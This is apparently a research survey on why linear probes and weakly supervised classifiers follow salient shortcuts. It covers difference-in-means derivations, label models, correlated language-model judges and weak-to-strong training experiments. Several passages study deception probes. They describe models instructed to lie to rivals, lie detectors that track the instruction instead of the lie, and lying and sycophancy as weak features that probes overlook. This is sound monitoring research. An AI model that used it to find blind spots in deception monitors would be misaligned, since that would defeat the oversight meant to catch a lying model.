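Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) found in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that probes trained without labels pick up whichever feature is most prominent, even a random word at the end of a prompt. Similarly, when labels fit two features equally well, a probe learns the more prominent one.

For difference in means, a short derivation gives the exact rule. Let y be +1 if an answer is wrong and −1 if it is correct, and let s be +1 if it is long and −1 if it is short. Suppose the activation is

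h = y**a** + s**b**

where **a** and **b** are orthogonal vectors. The length of **a** measures how strongly wrongness shows, and the length of **b** does the same for the length of the answer.

When y and s agree on every training example, the examples labeled 1 have the activation **a** + **b** and the others have −(**a** + **b**). The probe direction is the difference, w = 2**a** + 2**b**. Now give the probe a long correct answer, with y = −1 and s = +1. Its score is

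w·(−**a** + **b**) = 2(|**b**|² − |**a**|²)

A short wrong answer gets the same score with the opposite sign. If **b** is longer than **a**, the probe ranks the long correct answer higher and so follows the shortcut. If **a** is longer, the probe follows the property. The labels don't affect which of these happens.

Logistic regression with a penalty on large weights finds the same direction here, because all the training activations lie on one line. Adding weight at right angles to that line would increase the penalty without changing any of their scores.

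If the features agree only some of the time, the labels do have an influence. Write g_y for the gap in average y between the two labeled groups, and g_s for the gap in average s. The direction is then

w = g_y**a** + g_s**b**

In the running example of the "wrong or long" labeler, the 600 flagged answers include 500 wrong ones and 200 long ones, so y averages 0.67 and s averages −0.33. The 400 unflagged answers are all short and correct, so both averages are −1. This gives g_y = 1.67 and g_s = 0.67. A long correct answer outranks a short wrong one when

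0.67|**b**|² > 1.67|**a**|²

that is, when the squared length of **b** is more than 2.5 times that of **a**. The same rule explains the earlier case in which doubling the length entry ruined the ranking, because doubling a feature multiplies its squared length by four.

The threshold rises as the labeler's mistakes become rarer. Suppose there are 500 correct and 500 wrong answers, and k of each are long. The threshold is then 250/k, which is 2.5 when k is 100 and 10 when k is 25. A shortcut that causes few labeling errors can therefore still dominate the ranking, but it has to be much more salient to do so.

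Real features are rarely exactly orthogonal. If **a** and **b** overlap, the condition in the running example becomes

|**b**|² + 1.5(**a**·**b**) > 2.5|**a**|²

so a positive overlap makes it easier for the shortcut to win.

### The game again

The same arithmetic may explain why some of the ally-trained probes reversed. In this case, y is the secret bit and s is the model's actual answer, both written as +1 or −1. If the model is always honest with allies, y and s agree on every ally trial and w = 2**a** + 2**b**. If it lies to every rival, s = −y on rival trials, so the ranking reverses whenever **b** is longer than **a**. **b** could plausibly be longer in late layers, where the model is about to produce its answer. If the model instead gives every rival the same answer, s is constant and adds the same amount to every score, so the ranking depends only on y.

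Another of Jayabahu's results fits this explanation. An instructed Mistral-7B lied to rivals on every trial and told allies the truth only 53% of the time. The ally-trained probe still scored 0.970 for truth. When the two bits are equally common, 53% honesty gives g_s = 0.12, compared with g_y = 2. To reverse the ranking, the feature for the model's answer would need a squared length about 17 times that of the truth feature.

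The instructed Gemma-2-9B fits less well. It lied on 79.7% of rival trials, so a probe that followed its answers would have scored around 0.2 for truth, far above the observed 0.015. The activations may encode a graded leaning towards the false answer, even when the model tells the truth. Jayabahu did not compare the probes with the models' answers on trials where the models made errors, so this explanation is untested.

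### Features that mostly agree

Perfect aliasing is the extreme case of something common in deception research. A cheap way to label examples of lying is to instruct a model to be honest in half of the prompts and deceptive in the other half, then use the instruction as the label. This is a heuristic label, because models don't always obey. Let h be the rate at which the model lies when told to be honest, and d the rate when told to deceive. Among questions where deceiving requires a lie, Jayabahu shows that the label matches what the model did at a rate of

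½[(1 − h) + d]

For a Gemma-2-9B that always obeyed, the instruction matched the behavior 100% of the time, so no probe trained on those labels could separate lying from having been told to lie. Llama-3.1-8B lied 11.8% of the time when told to be honest and 68.8% of the time when told to lie, so the instruction matched its behavior 78.5% of the time, averaged over the two instructions.

Here the label is the shortcut itself, so g_s = 2. The gap for actual lying is 2(d − h), or 1.14 for Llama-3.1-8B. By the rule above, the squared length of the lying feature would have to be about 1.75 times that of the instruction feature for a difference-in-means probe to follow lying.

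Some researchers insert prewritten responses instead of letting the model answer. Jayabahu did this with responses that contained nothing about the bit, and therefore no lies. The probe still detected the deceptive instruction, with AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.95 on wordings and trials not used in training, so its success could not have depended on lying.

Trusted labels don't remove the problem either. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, compares whether an answer is correct with whether the model that gave it judges it correct. The two usually agree. Lu had four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters answer math questions and questions about film actors, eight times each. For each question, Lu kept one correct and one wrong answer and asked the model to judge them, dropping the question if either judgment was uncertain. Lu took activations from the end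 of each answer, before the model saw the request to judge it.

Lu then used difference in means on answers labeled by their actual correctness to find a correctness direction in one subject, and tested it in the other. On test answers where correctness and the model's judgment conflicted, the probe tended to score wrong answers that the model endorsed above correct answers that it rejected. This happened for all four models, whichever subject was used for training, even though the training data included both kinds of answers. AUROCs for this wrong ranking ranged from 0.567 to 0.874.

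The formula shows how this could happen. With true labels, g_y is 2, and g_s is twice the difference between the share of correct answers the model endorses and the share of wrong answers it endorses. If a model endorsed 80% of its correct answers and 40% of its wrong ones, g_s would be 0.8. The probe would then rely more on the model's own judgment than on correctness if the squared length of the judgment feature were more than 2.5 times that of the correctness feature.

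Poor transfer between subjects might explain part of the result, because the direction for a correct calculation may differ from the one for a correct name. But Lu also estimated a correctness direction within a single subject, giving equal weight to endorsed and rejected answers, and it still ranked the conflicting answers in the wrong order in seven of eight cases. Overlap between the features could cause this, since even a probe with w = **a** scores an endorsed wrong answer above a rejected correct one if **a**·**b** exceeds |**a**|². Lu selected questions with confident judgments and mixed results, so the study doesn't show how often such conflicts arise in ordinary use.

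### Reducing the effect of salience

Penalized logistic regression also favors salient features when the features agree only partly, as Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026) explain in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*. The more a feature varies, the smaller the weight a probe needs on it to change the score by a given amount. Because the penalty grows with the square of the weight, using a feature that varies twice as much incurs a quarter of the penalty.

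Their remedy is whitening, which removes the correlations between directions in the activations and rescales them to have equal variance. In the running example, difference in means on whitened activations gives scores proportional to 0.4y + 0.25s, whatever the norms of **a** and **b**. A short wrong answer gets 0.15 and a long correct one gets −0.15, so the ranking is right even if answer length is extremely salient. The probe still gives length some weight, and with a low enough cutoff it would still copy the labeler.

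Whitening can't help when the property and the shortcut always agree. In the example, all the variation then lies along **a** + **b**, and rescaling along that direction doesn't separate **a** from **b**.

Holstege and colleagues tested whitening in a simulation where the shortcut agreed with the true label on 90% of the training examples and had five times the property's scale. The training set had 1,000 examples with about 2,000 features, nearly all of them noise. Ordinary logistic regression classified most examples by the shortcut. It used the noise to fit the other 10%, in effect memorizing the only examples that distinguished the property from the shortcut. With whitening, the classifier relied mainly on the property.

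They also trained probes on image networks, using pictures of birds in which the background usually predicts the type of bird. Whitening raised accuracy by 13.5 percentage points on the worst-performing combination of bird type and background. It also improved results on a hair color benchmark where gender is the shortcut. It made no significant difference on MultiNLI, the one text benchmark, where the task is to judge how two sentences are related and the shortcut is a negation word.

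Holstege and colleagues suggest that negation may not be very salient and may sometimes be useful for the task. They acknowledge that whitening assumes the salient features are the shortcuts. When the target property is more salient than the shortcut, whitening removes that advantage.

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) apply a similar correction to the difference-in-means direction, multiplying it by the inverse of the covariance matrix within the labeled groups. They use the correction only when the test data resemble the training data, and use the plain difference everywhere else. The correction depends on how features vary together in the training set, which may differ in a new dataset.

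Changing the training data can break the agreement between the property and the shortcut. Marks and Tegmark trained truth probes on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France". For LLaMA-2-70B, the correlation between the truth of these statements and the probability of their text was 0.85. Adding "not" to the statements changed the correlation to −0.63, because the model still assigns a high probability to "France" after "The city of Paris is not in". Probes trained on statements together with their negations were more accurate on other datasets. Most of that gain came from other negated statements, but adding "smaller than" comparisons to "larger than" ones also helped on very different material.

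### Which features are salient

A 2026 study done at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, measured which of 37 text features a classifier learns when features agree completely in the training data. In one experiment, all the code in the training set contained Spanish text and all the prose was in English. The classifier's results on English code and Spanish prose showed that it had learned to recognize the language rather than whether the text was code.

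The study ran 1,326 such contests on Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model. They covered 663 pairs of features, each in two versions. For example, one version paired Spanish with code, and the other paired English with code. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote most of the passages, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked that each had the intended features. For each contest, the study compared a fully fine-tuned model with linear probes, including one that averaged the activations over the whole passage.

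The outcome of each contest was the average log-odds with which the classifier favored one feature over the other on the test passages. The study then gave every feature a strength score, like a chess rating, so that the difference between two features' scores predicts the outcome of their contest. To test these predictions, it left out one pair at a time, calculated the scores from the other pairs and predicted the missing outcome. The predicted winner was correct for 96.5% of pairs with probes and 92.4% with fine-tuning.

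For probes, a feature's strength closely followed how far it moved the average activation. The derivation predicts this, because under complete agreement the outcome depends on |**b**|² − |**a**|², to which each feature contributes one number. The ranking of features for probes was almost the same in four other models, including one with 32 billion parameters. In fine-tuning, a feature's strength followed the activations much less closely.

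The strongest features included the language of the text and leetspeak, which replaces letters with digits. Among the weakest were lying, sycophancy, harmful advice and a writer's references to being an AI. This is a problem for safety probes because an automatic judge's labels are likely to depend partly on surface features such as tone, jargon or hedging. If one of these features always coincides with lying in the training data, a probe will probably learn to detect that feature rather than lying.

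Lying may have been weak because a passage counted as lying if it contained a single clear falsehood, which averaging over the whole passage could dilute. But making the weaker feature more intense, for example by making every sentence false, hardly helped. Across features, the change moved the probes' log-odds by only 0.22 on average, while clear contests had margins of 5 to 20. The winner changed in only one of the 663 probe contests. Lying and sycophancy also stayed near the bottom at every layer.

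These rankings depend on what else varies in the data. Marks and Tegmark designed short statements that differed in little besides their truth, and in LLaMA-2-13B and 70B the true and false statements separated along the two directions of greatest variation. A property that is less salient than language or style in mixed text can therefore be the most salient feature in a controlled dataset.

Telling the model which feature to use did not help the probes. The study put an instruction before each passage, for example to classify the passage by how many specific figures it contains and ignore everything else. Fine-tuned models usually shifted towards the named feature, but the probe that averaged over the passage barely did. The instruction changed the model's answers much more than its representation of the passage.

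The author describes the study's rigor as modest. AI tools carried out most of the experiments, and nobody reviewed the code in detail. The author thinks at least one conclusion is more likely than not to be wrong, but gives the overall story around an 80% chance of being right. The author's biggest worry is how the AI-written passages were generated. The derivation independently supports the claim about what makes a feature strong for probes, but the low rank of lying and sycophancy depends more on the passages.

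The study also tested adding one of the two missing combinations to the training set, such as English code labeled as code, so that the shortcut and the intended feature no longer always agreed. Classifiers then classified the other missing combination correctly in 69% of pairs. They failed consistently when the shortcut was much stronger than the intended feature, and most of those failures involved lying and other safety-related behaviors.

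## Combining several heuristics into one label

A shortcut that misleads one labeler may not mislead another. If a keyword rule, a similarity score and a language-model judge make different mistakes, comparing their labels can expose many of those mistakes. The standard method for doing this predates language-model judges and estimates how reliable each heuristic is without using true labels.

### Data programming

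Data programming builds a training set from several heuristics without anyone labeling the training examples by hand. Ratner, Bach and colleagues (2017), in *Snorkel*, describe the first complete system for it, which works in five steps:

1. People write labeling functions, which are usually short programs that vote on an example or abstain. In a task about drug side effects, one function looks for the word "causes" between a chemical and a disease. It votes yes if the chemical comes first and no if the disease does, and it abstains if the word is missing.
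2. Snorkel runs every function on every unlabeled example. The votes form a label matrix, with a row for each example and a column for each function.
3. Snorkel fits a label model to the matrix. This is a generative model, meaning that it treats the votes as noisy products of a hidden variable, the true class. It has parameters for how often each function votes and how often it is right, and optional ones for pairs of functions that tend to vote alike. Snorkel picks the parameters that make the observed votes most probable, adding up the probabilities over both possible classes of each example.
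4. The fitted model gives each example a probabilistic label ỹ, the probability that it belongs to the class given its votes.
5. A final classifier trains on these labels. Its loss is the average of the losses for the two classes, weighted by ỹ and 1 − ỹ.

A probe can replace the final classifier. In logistic regression, ỹ replaces y in the loss. A difference-in-means probe can weight examples by ỹ and 1 − ỹ when it averages the two groups.

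The fourth step applies Bayes' rule. Suppose three heuristics vote on whether an answer is wrong, with accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70%. If their errors are independent and wrong answers are as common as correct ones, a "wrong" vote multiplies the odds that the answer is wrong by 9, 4 or 2.33, depending on the heuristic, and a "correct" vote divides the odds by the same factor. When the first two vote "wrong" and the third votes "correct", the odds are 9 × 4 / 2.33, or about 15 to 1, and ỹ is 0.94.

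In 2017, Ratner and colleagues tested Snorkel on four tasks that involved extracting facts from text. They measured performance with F1, which combines the share of flagged cases that are right with the share of true cases found. On finding married couples in news articles, the final classifier scored 54.2, the same as one trained on crowdworkers' labels. Labels from matching the articles against an existing database gave 15.4. On drug side effects, Snorkel scored 45.3 and hand labels 47.3. In a comparison on six tasks, weighting the functions with a label model beat an unweighted average of their votes on every task, by 0.5 to 5.5 points.

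The final classifier beat the label model's labels on three of the four text tasks, mainly by finding true cases that the label model had missed. For example, it recognized a side effect that all 33 functions had abstained on. This is evidence that a classifier can extend heuristics to new cases, but it doesn't show that the classifier corrects them where they vote wrongly.

One of the other tasks is closer to training a probe. The functions used radiologists' reports, while the classifier used only the chest X-rays. The classifier reached an AUROC of 0.72, compared with 0.76 for one trained on hand labels. Heuristics for a probe also use text while the probe uses activations, but activations contain much more information about the text's wording and style than an X-ray contains about a report's.

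### Estimating accuracy from agreement

*Fast and Three-rious* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) shows that three heuristics are enough to measure each one's accuracy without knowing any true answers, and that the solution takes only a few lines of algebra.

Let y be +1 if an answer is wrong and −1 if it is correct, and let λ₁, λ₂ and λ₃ be three heuristics' votes, also +1 or −1. Assume that the two classes are equally common and that each heuristic errs equally often on both. The product λ₁y is +1 when the first heuristic is right and −1 when it is wrong, so its average is

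a₁ = 2 × accuracy − 1

which is also the heuristic's correlation with the truth. Accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70% give correlations of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4.

Since y² is always 1, the product of two votes can be rewritten as

λ₁λ₂ = (λ₁y)(λ₂y)

If the two heuristics' errors are independent given the true class, the average of the right-hand side is a₁a₂. The average of the left-hand side needs no true labels, because it is just the rate at which the heuristics agree minus the rate at which they disagree. Write P₁₂ for this average. Three heuristics give three equations, P₁₂ = a₁a₂, P₁₃ = a₁a₃ and P₂₃ = a₂a₃, with the solution

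a₁ = √(P₁₂P₁₃ / P₂₃)

and similarly for the other two. In the example, the pairwise products are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. The formula gives a₁ = √(0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24) = 0.8, which is an accuracy of 90%, and it returns the other two accuracies exactly as well.

The square root doesn't determine the sign, because reversing the outputs of all three heuristics would give the same products. Fu and colleagues resolve this by assuming the heuristics are better than random on average. With more than three heuristics, they take the mean or median of the estimates from all possible triplets. Their method found the parameters 170 times faster on average than earlier approaches, with equal or better results.

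### When the heuristics share a bias

If the first two heuristics tend to make the same mistakes, they could still be 90% and 80% accurate but both be wrong on 7.5% of answers, instead of the 2% expected by chance. This would raise their product from 0.48 to 0.70, and the formula would attribute the extra agreement to accuracy. It would estimate accuracies of about 98%, 86% and 67%, which are too high for the two biased heuristics and too low for the unbiased one.

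The mistake also affects the probabilistic labels. When the first two heuristics vote "wrong" and the third votes "correct", the label model assigns a 99.5% probability that the answer is wrong, but the true probability is 82%. A probe trained on these labels would learn the two heuristics' shared mistakes as near certainties.

In the worst case, the heuristics have nothing in common except the shortcut. Suppose all three respond only to whether an answer is long, and are right about length 90%, 80% and 70% of the time. Their pairwise products are again 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24, so the label model again estimates their accuracies as 90%, 80% and 70%, but these are accuracies at detecting length. If length correctly predicts whether an answer is wrong 60% of the time, the heuristics' accuracies at detecting wrong answers are 58%, 56% and 54%.

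| Situation | Pairwise products | Estimated accuracies | True accuracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 0.48, 0.32, 0.24 | 90%, 80%, 70% | 90%, 80%, 70% |
| First two share a bias | 0.70, 0.32, 0.24 | 98%, 86%, 67% | 90%, 80%, 70% |
| All three respond to length | 0.48, 0.32, 0.24 | 90%, 80%, 70% | 58%, 56%, 54% |

The first and last rows have identical products, so we can't use them to distinguish a good set of heuristics from a set of length detectors. A label model finds whatever best explains the agreement among the heuristics, and this is the target property only if their errors are unrelated.

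*A Baseline Generative Probabilistic Model for Weakly Supervised Learning* (Papadopoulos, Silavong and Moran, 2023) replaces Snorkel's label model with factor analysis, a general statistical method for finding a hidden variable behind the shared variation in a set of measurements. Nothing in the method refers to truth. The paper turns the hidden variable into labels by splitting it at its median, which suits balanced classes. On the news articles, where only 8% of the test pairs are married, this gave 86% accuracy, compared with 92% for answering "no" every time. Factor analysis still beat Snorkel there by 22 points of F1.

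Ratner and colleagues give an example in which a label model estimates higher accuracy for the worse heuristics. Five of the ten heuristics are 99% accurate and make independent errors. The other five are copies of one another and are 50% accurate. A label model that assumes all ten are independent estimates that the copies are 100% accurate and the good heuristics are 50% accurate.

This happens because fitting the label model means finding the hidden variable that makes the votes most probable, and so takes the fewest bits to record them. If the hidden variable is the truth, the five good functions are almost fully predictable, but the five copies are treated as independent coin tosses, and recording all ten votes takes about 6.4 bits per example. If the hidden variable is the copies' shared vote, the copies are fully predictable and the good functions are treated as coin tosses, which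 takes 6.0 bits. The second option takes fewer bits because the copies always agree with each other, while the good functions agree only about 98% of the time.

Most real heuristics respond partly to the property and partly to something else. Suppose a heuristic's average vote is 0.4y + 0.4s, where y is +1 for a correct answer and −1 for an incorrect one, s is +1 for a long answer and −1 for a short one, and length is unrelated to correctness. Each such heuristic is 70% accurate. The votes of any two have an average product of 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32, so the triplet method estimates each heuristic's accuracy at 78%.

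Adding more of these heuristics raises the accuracy of a majority vote toward 75%, but no further. On long wrong answers and short correct ones, each heuristic is right 90% of the time, so the majority of a large number of them is almost always right. On the other half of the answers, length and correctness have equal and opposite effects on each heuristic, so the vote is right only half the time. If the coefficient for length rises to 0.5, length slightly outweighs correctness in each vote. That is enough for a large majority to follow length whenever the two conflict, and accuracy approaches 50%.

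### Learning which heuristics depend on each other

A label model can include the dependencies between heuristics if someone knows what they are. Otherwise it has to infer them from the votes, which *Learning Dependency Structures for Weak Supervision Models* (2019) does without any true labels.

Three heuristics leave nothing to check, because there are three products and three unknown accuracies. Four heuristics have six products and four unknowns. If all their errors are independent, then

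P₁₂P₃₄ = P₁₃P₂₄ = P₁₄P₂₃

since each side equals a₁a₂a₃a₄. Add a fourth heuristic with an accuracy of 75% to the example where the first two share a bias. The three quantities are now 0.140, 0.096 and 0.096, so something is wrong. But the mismatch doesn't show whether the dependent pair is the first and second heuristics or the third and fourth, since either could produce these numbers. A fifth heuristic with independent errors would settle it.

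This check can detect a bias only if some of the heuristics lack it. If all four respond only to length, the three quantities are equal and the check finds no problem. Methods for learning dependencies generally assume that dependencies are few, because a dependency can be detected only by comparison with heuristics that don't have it.

Modeling the dependencies between heuristics can hurt the final classifier, even when those dependencies are real. *Dependency Structure Misspecification in Multi-Source Weak Supervision Models* (Rühling Cachay, Boecking and Dubrawski, 2021) used 135 labeling functions to classify film reviews and 85 to tell professors' biographies from teachers'. Most looked for one or two words, so many were related. For instance, the function for "not worth" should overrule the one for "worth". The paper identified the strongest dependencies using the true labels, which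 are not normally available. Modeling a few of them raised the final classifier's AUROC on film reviews by less than 0.005. Modeling more than a handful lowered it by up to 0.04 on one task and 0.08 on the other, compared with ignoring them all.

Rühling Cachay and colleagues suspect that these functions were already close to independent and that the more complicated models needed more data. The results for Snorkel were similar but milder. Adding the strongest dependencies improved F1 on drug side effects by 0.7 points, but adding more eventually lowered it. Ignoring dependencies probably works much better for word-matching functions, which people can write to look for different things, than for judges built from language models.

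### How independent are language-model judges?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one multiple-choice benchmark with 71 models, two models that both answered a question wrongly chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Picking at random among the wrong answers would give 33%. Some of the excess must come from wrong answers that are more tempting than others, but when most models are tempted by the same wrong answer, they make the kind of shared error that a label model mistakes for the truth. Models from the same company shared more errors. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

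Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured what this does to a panel. Nine judges from seven model families decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or neither. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into an effective number of independent votes,

n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

where k is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation. For this panel it gives 2.2. However many similar judges one adds, n_eff can't exceed 1/ρ, or about 2.6.

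The panel of nine judges was 72.0% accurate, and its best judge was 71.8% accurate. On a second dataset, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 points. Kohli estimated that independent judges with the same individual accuracies would have reached about 94% on the first dataset, and found that some items being hard for all the judges explained only a small part of the shortfall. When all nine judges agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, so about one in eleven labels would still be wrong if only unanimous labels were kept. Some of these errors may be debatable, because the ground truth was the majority view of 100 people and a third of the items came from those on which people disagreed most.

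The newest judges are more accurate but not more independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 which of two responses was better. They were 91% to 93% accurate on a standard benchmark, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, so the three judges were equivalent to only 1.4 independent ones.

The triplet formula shows how this would mislead a label model. If each judge is 92% accurate and the correlation between any two is 0.56, the average product of two votes is 0.87. The formula would then estimate each judge's accuracy at about 97%, which implies an error rate of about 3%, less than half the true rate of 8%.

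Choosing judges of different kinds helps more than adding similar ones. Hossain and colleagues found an average error correlation of only 0.07 between a leading proprietary judge and a small open one. Combining six proprietary judges with five open ones doubled the effective number of judges, which measures independence but not accuracy, from 1.9 to 3.8. But the combined panel's majority vote was 91.5% accurate, below the 93.3% of GPT, Claude and Grok alone, because the small judges were much less accurate.

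A low average correlation can also be falsely reassuring. When Hossain and colleagues planted errors in a small group of judges, the correlation sometimes fell while the majority became less reliable. They recommend using a small set of trusted examples to look for shared mistakes and choose a voting rule. In their tests on eight datasets about factual accuracy, this method selected a plain majority vote every time.

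Even judges that work differently can share errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared language-model judges, which write an explanation, with "decision models", which output only a probability for each permitted answer. On all seven panels where judges rated text on a scale, the judges agreed with one another more than with the human ratings. For learners' essays, agreement was 0.38 among one set of judges and 0.18 between those judges and people, where 1 is perfect agreement. When a decision model called Jev was most confident and wrong, 96% of the language models' verdicts repeated its answer, compared with the 50% expected if their errors were independent.

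Part of this pattern may come from the judges applying a stricter standard than people do. On six of the seven panels, Jev and every language-model judge gave lower ratings on average than people did. People may follow conventions that the written criteria leave out, in which case the lower ratings would reflect that stricter standard rather than errors in applying the criteria. A label model would still treat the judges' shared standard as the truth and estimate that they are highly accurate, and a probe trained on its labels would learn the same standard.

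### Modeling the shared bias

Kohli tested whether better ways of combining votes could make up for correlated judges. The methods included the Dawid–Skene model (1979), which estimates each annotator's error rates from the votes, and weighting judges by accuracy. Even with access to the correct answers, the methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges. Both adjust how much each judge counts, which does little when most judges make the same mistake.

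*CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) adds further hidden variables to the label model so that it can separate quality from a bias such as a preference for long answers. It first splits the relationships between the judges' scores into links between individual judges and broad patterns that affect many judges at once. The broad patterns should include quality and any shared biases. In scores for scientific peer reviews, for instance, one pattern that *CARE* classed as a bias had a correlation of 0.49 with review length.

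The votes alone don't show which pattern reflects quality. For numerical scores, CARE assumes that the strongest one does. The same condition applied in the earlier example, where the majority vote followed whichever of correctness and length had the larger coefficient. Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human ratings when the assumption is doubtful. In *Weak Supervision for Improved Precision in Search Systems*, Vasudevan (2025) sets the weights of LinkedIn's job-search heuristics entirely from a few thousand human-labeled examples, and calls Snorkel's label model a "consensus model".

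Zhao and colleagues compared methods on six classification and preference datasets, using 11 to 20 small models as judges. The table shows three of the datasets. The first concerns which of two answers is better, the second which is safer, and the third which of two posts readers preferred.

| Method | Better answer | Safer answer | Preferred post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 70.1% | 69.8% | 62.6% |
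| Snorkel-style label model | 57.5% | 57.0% | 61.9% |
| Dawid–Skene | 55.1% | 54.8% | 61.2% |
| CARE, first version | 69.1% | 69.0% | 54.3% |
| CARE, second version | 77.9% | 73.1% | 69.5% |

On the first two datasets, the label models that assume independence did more than 12 points worse than a majority vote. They beat it on the other three datasets, which the table leaves out, so assuming independence isn't always harmful. The second version of CARE beat the majority vote on all six datasets. But the first version was the best method on two of the six and the worst on readers' preferences, and someone without true labels could not have known which version to use.

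### What a probe gains

Combining labels helps a probe most when each heuristic has its own shortcut. In the earlier set of 1,000 answers, 500 are wrong and a fifth are long. Suppose a fifth also contain jargon, a fifth contain hedging, and the three features are independent of each other and of correctness. One labeler flags answers that are wrong or long, another flags those that are wrong or contain jargon, and a third flags those that are wrong or hedged. Each mislabels 100 correct answers. A majority vote mislabels only the 52 correct answers that have at least two of the three features.

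Majority labels affect a difference-in-means probe more than the drop in errors suggests. With the "wrong or long" labeler alone, the probe ranks answers more by length than by wrongness once |**b**|² is more than 2.5 times |**a**|², as derived earlier. Majority labels raise this threshold to 8.75, assuming that jargon and hedging have their own orthogonal directions. Length still slightly predicts the combined label, so it can dominate the ranking if it is salient enough.

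A stricter rule keeps only the answers on which all three labelers agree. The labels are then almost perfect, with four errors in 760 answers, but the threshold falls to 4.8. The labeler that penalizes length wrongly flags every long correct answer, so requiring agreement removes nearly all the examples that could correct the probe, as the filter did in the retraining example.

| Training labels | Label errors | \|**b**\|² needed for length to win, as a multiple of \|**a**\|² |
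|---|---|---|
| One labeler | 100 of 1,000 | 2.5 |
| Majority of three with different shortcuts | 52 of 1,000 | 8.75 |
| Only answers where those three agree | 4 of 760 | 4.8 |
| Majority of three that all flag long answers | 100 of 1,000 | 2.5 |

In the last row, all three labelers make the same 100 mistakes, so the probe learns exactly what it would have learned from one of them. Judges from similar models come closest to this case.

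However, the probe doesn't always learn a mistake that the heuristics share. Suppose three heuristics compare answers with the same list of reference answers, and a few entries are wrong. All three will mislabel answers to those questions, and no label model can detect it. But if the activations don't predict which entries are wrong, these errors are random for the probe and largely average out. The probe learns errors that the heuristics share and the activations can predict, such as a shared bias toward a confident tone or against long answers.

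This makes the choice of heuristics more important than their number. In *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations*, Salehmohamed, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) used a promising mix of heuristics to detect answers that a passage doesn't support. They checked whether Llama-2-7B's answer contained a reference answer, measured how similar the two were in meaning, and asked another model, Mistral-7B, for a verdict. But they merged the first two checks into one label, which left two labels per answer. Two labels have only one pairwise product, which isn't enough to estimate two accuracies.

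In the end they trained their probes on Mistral's verdicts alone. The best probe, a small transformer, reached an AUROC of 0.86 on new answers, but those answers also had only automatic labels. The two labelers disagreed most often on answers that resembled the reference but went beyond what the passage supported. Checking a sample of those answers by hand would have shown which labeler was right and whether the probe reproduced Mistral's errors.

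## Experiments with strong models trained on weaker labels

A probe may correct even the mistakes that all its heuristics share, if the activations contain better information about the property than the labels do. Most experiments on this question follow a design from OpenAI's 2023 weak-to-strong study. The researchers wanted to know whether people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. They had no such systems to test, so they used a small language model in place of the people and a large one in place of the more capable system.

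### The design

Each experiment needs three models:

1. The weak supervisor is a small pretrained model, fine-tuned with true labels on half of the data. Its accuracy is the floor.
2. The student is a large pretrained model. It trains on the supervisor's predictions for the other half of the data and never sees a true label.
3. The ceiling model is another copy of the large model, fine-tuned with true labels.

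The performance gap recovered (PGR) is 0 for perfect copying and 1 for matching the ceiling. All the models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and the largest took about ten million times as much computation to pretrain as the smallest.

This labeler differs from most automatic ones because it learned the task from true labels. A keyword rule, or a judge with a bias against long answers, may make more systematic mistakes, so these results could be better than those heuristic labels usually produce.

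### Results on three kinds of task

OpenAI used 22 language datasets on subjects such as ethics, common sense and sentiment, all turned into yes-or-no questions. It also used chess puzzles, where the model has to find the best next move, and ChatGPT's preference data, where the model has to predict which of two replies a person preferred.

| Task | PGR with ordinary fine-tuning | Effect of a larger student on PGR |
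|---|---|---|
| Language datasets | Above 20% even for the widest gaps, often above 50% for the largest students | Rises |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors, above 40% for some narrow gaps | Falls |
| ChatGPT preferences | About 10%, almost never above 20% | Little benefit |

Students beat their supervisors in almost every setting. In chess, though, some students with very weak supervisors did worse than the same large model without fine-tuning. Adding two models of intermediate size between the supervisor and the student raised PGR in chess. Each intermediate model learned from the one below it and relabeled puzzles for the one above. The same procedure brought only small improvements on the language datasets and none on preferences.

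To make the preference task more salient to the student, the researchers first fine-tuned it to predict the text of the conversations, ignoring which replies people had preferred, and then trained it on weak labels. This raised PGR by roughly 10 to 20 points.

Weak labels may mostly show the student which task to do. On seven of the language datasets, OpenAI put five weakly labeled examples in the prompt instead of fine-tuning. For the largest students, this worked about as well as fine-tuning on the weak labels, or better. Five examples can show the task, but they can hardly convey the supervisor's pattern of errors. OpenAI cautions that these results may overstate how well prompting works, because the models had probably seen many similar questions during pretraining.

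### How much the students copied

OpenAI also measured how often the student agreed with its supervisor, both when the supervisor was right and when it was wrong. On all three kinds of task, agreement was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy, which is the same sign of copying as in the experiment on science questions.

The students picked up these mistakes quickly. In preference training, they saw each example only once, but when a student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then started falling well before the end of training. This decline can be explained by the student learning its supervisor's habits, but not by it memorizing individual examples.

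The researchers then calculated how much higher PGR would have been if they had stopped training at the best point, as judged by true labels. On preferences, the gain was about 5 points. On the language datasets, it was 15 points compared with the end of training and 10 points compared with stopping based on held-out weak labels, so using weak labels for validation captured only about a third of the possible improvement.

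Larger students repeated fewer of the supervisor's errors than smaller ones did. OpenAI found this surprising, because a larger model has more capacity to fit any set of labels, and suggested that pretrained models may have trouble fitting each other's mistakes when data is limited. Higher accuracy explains part of the trend, since a larger model makes fewer mistakes of every kind, including the supervisor's.

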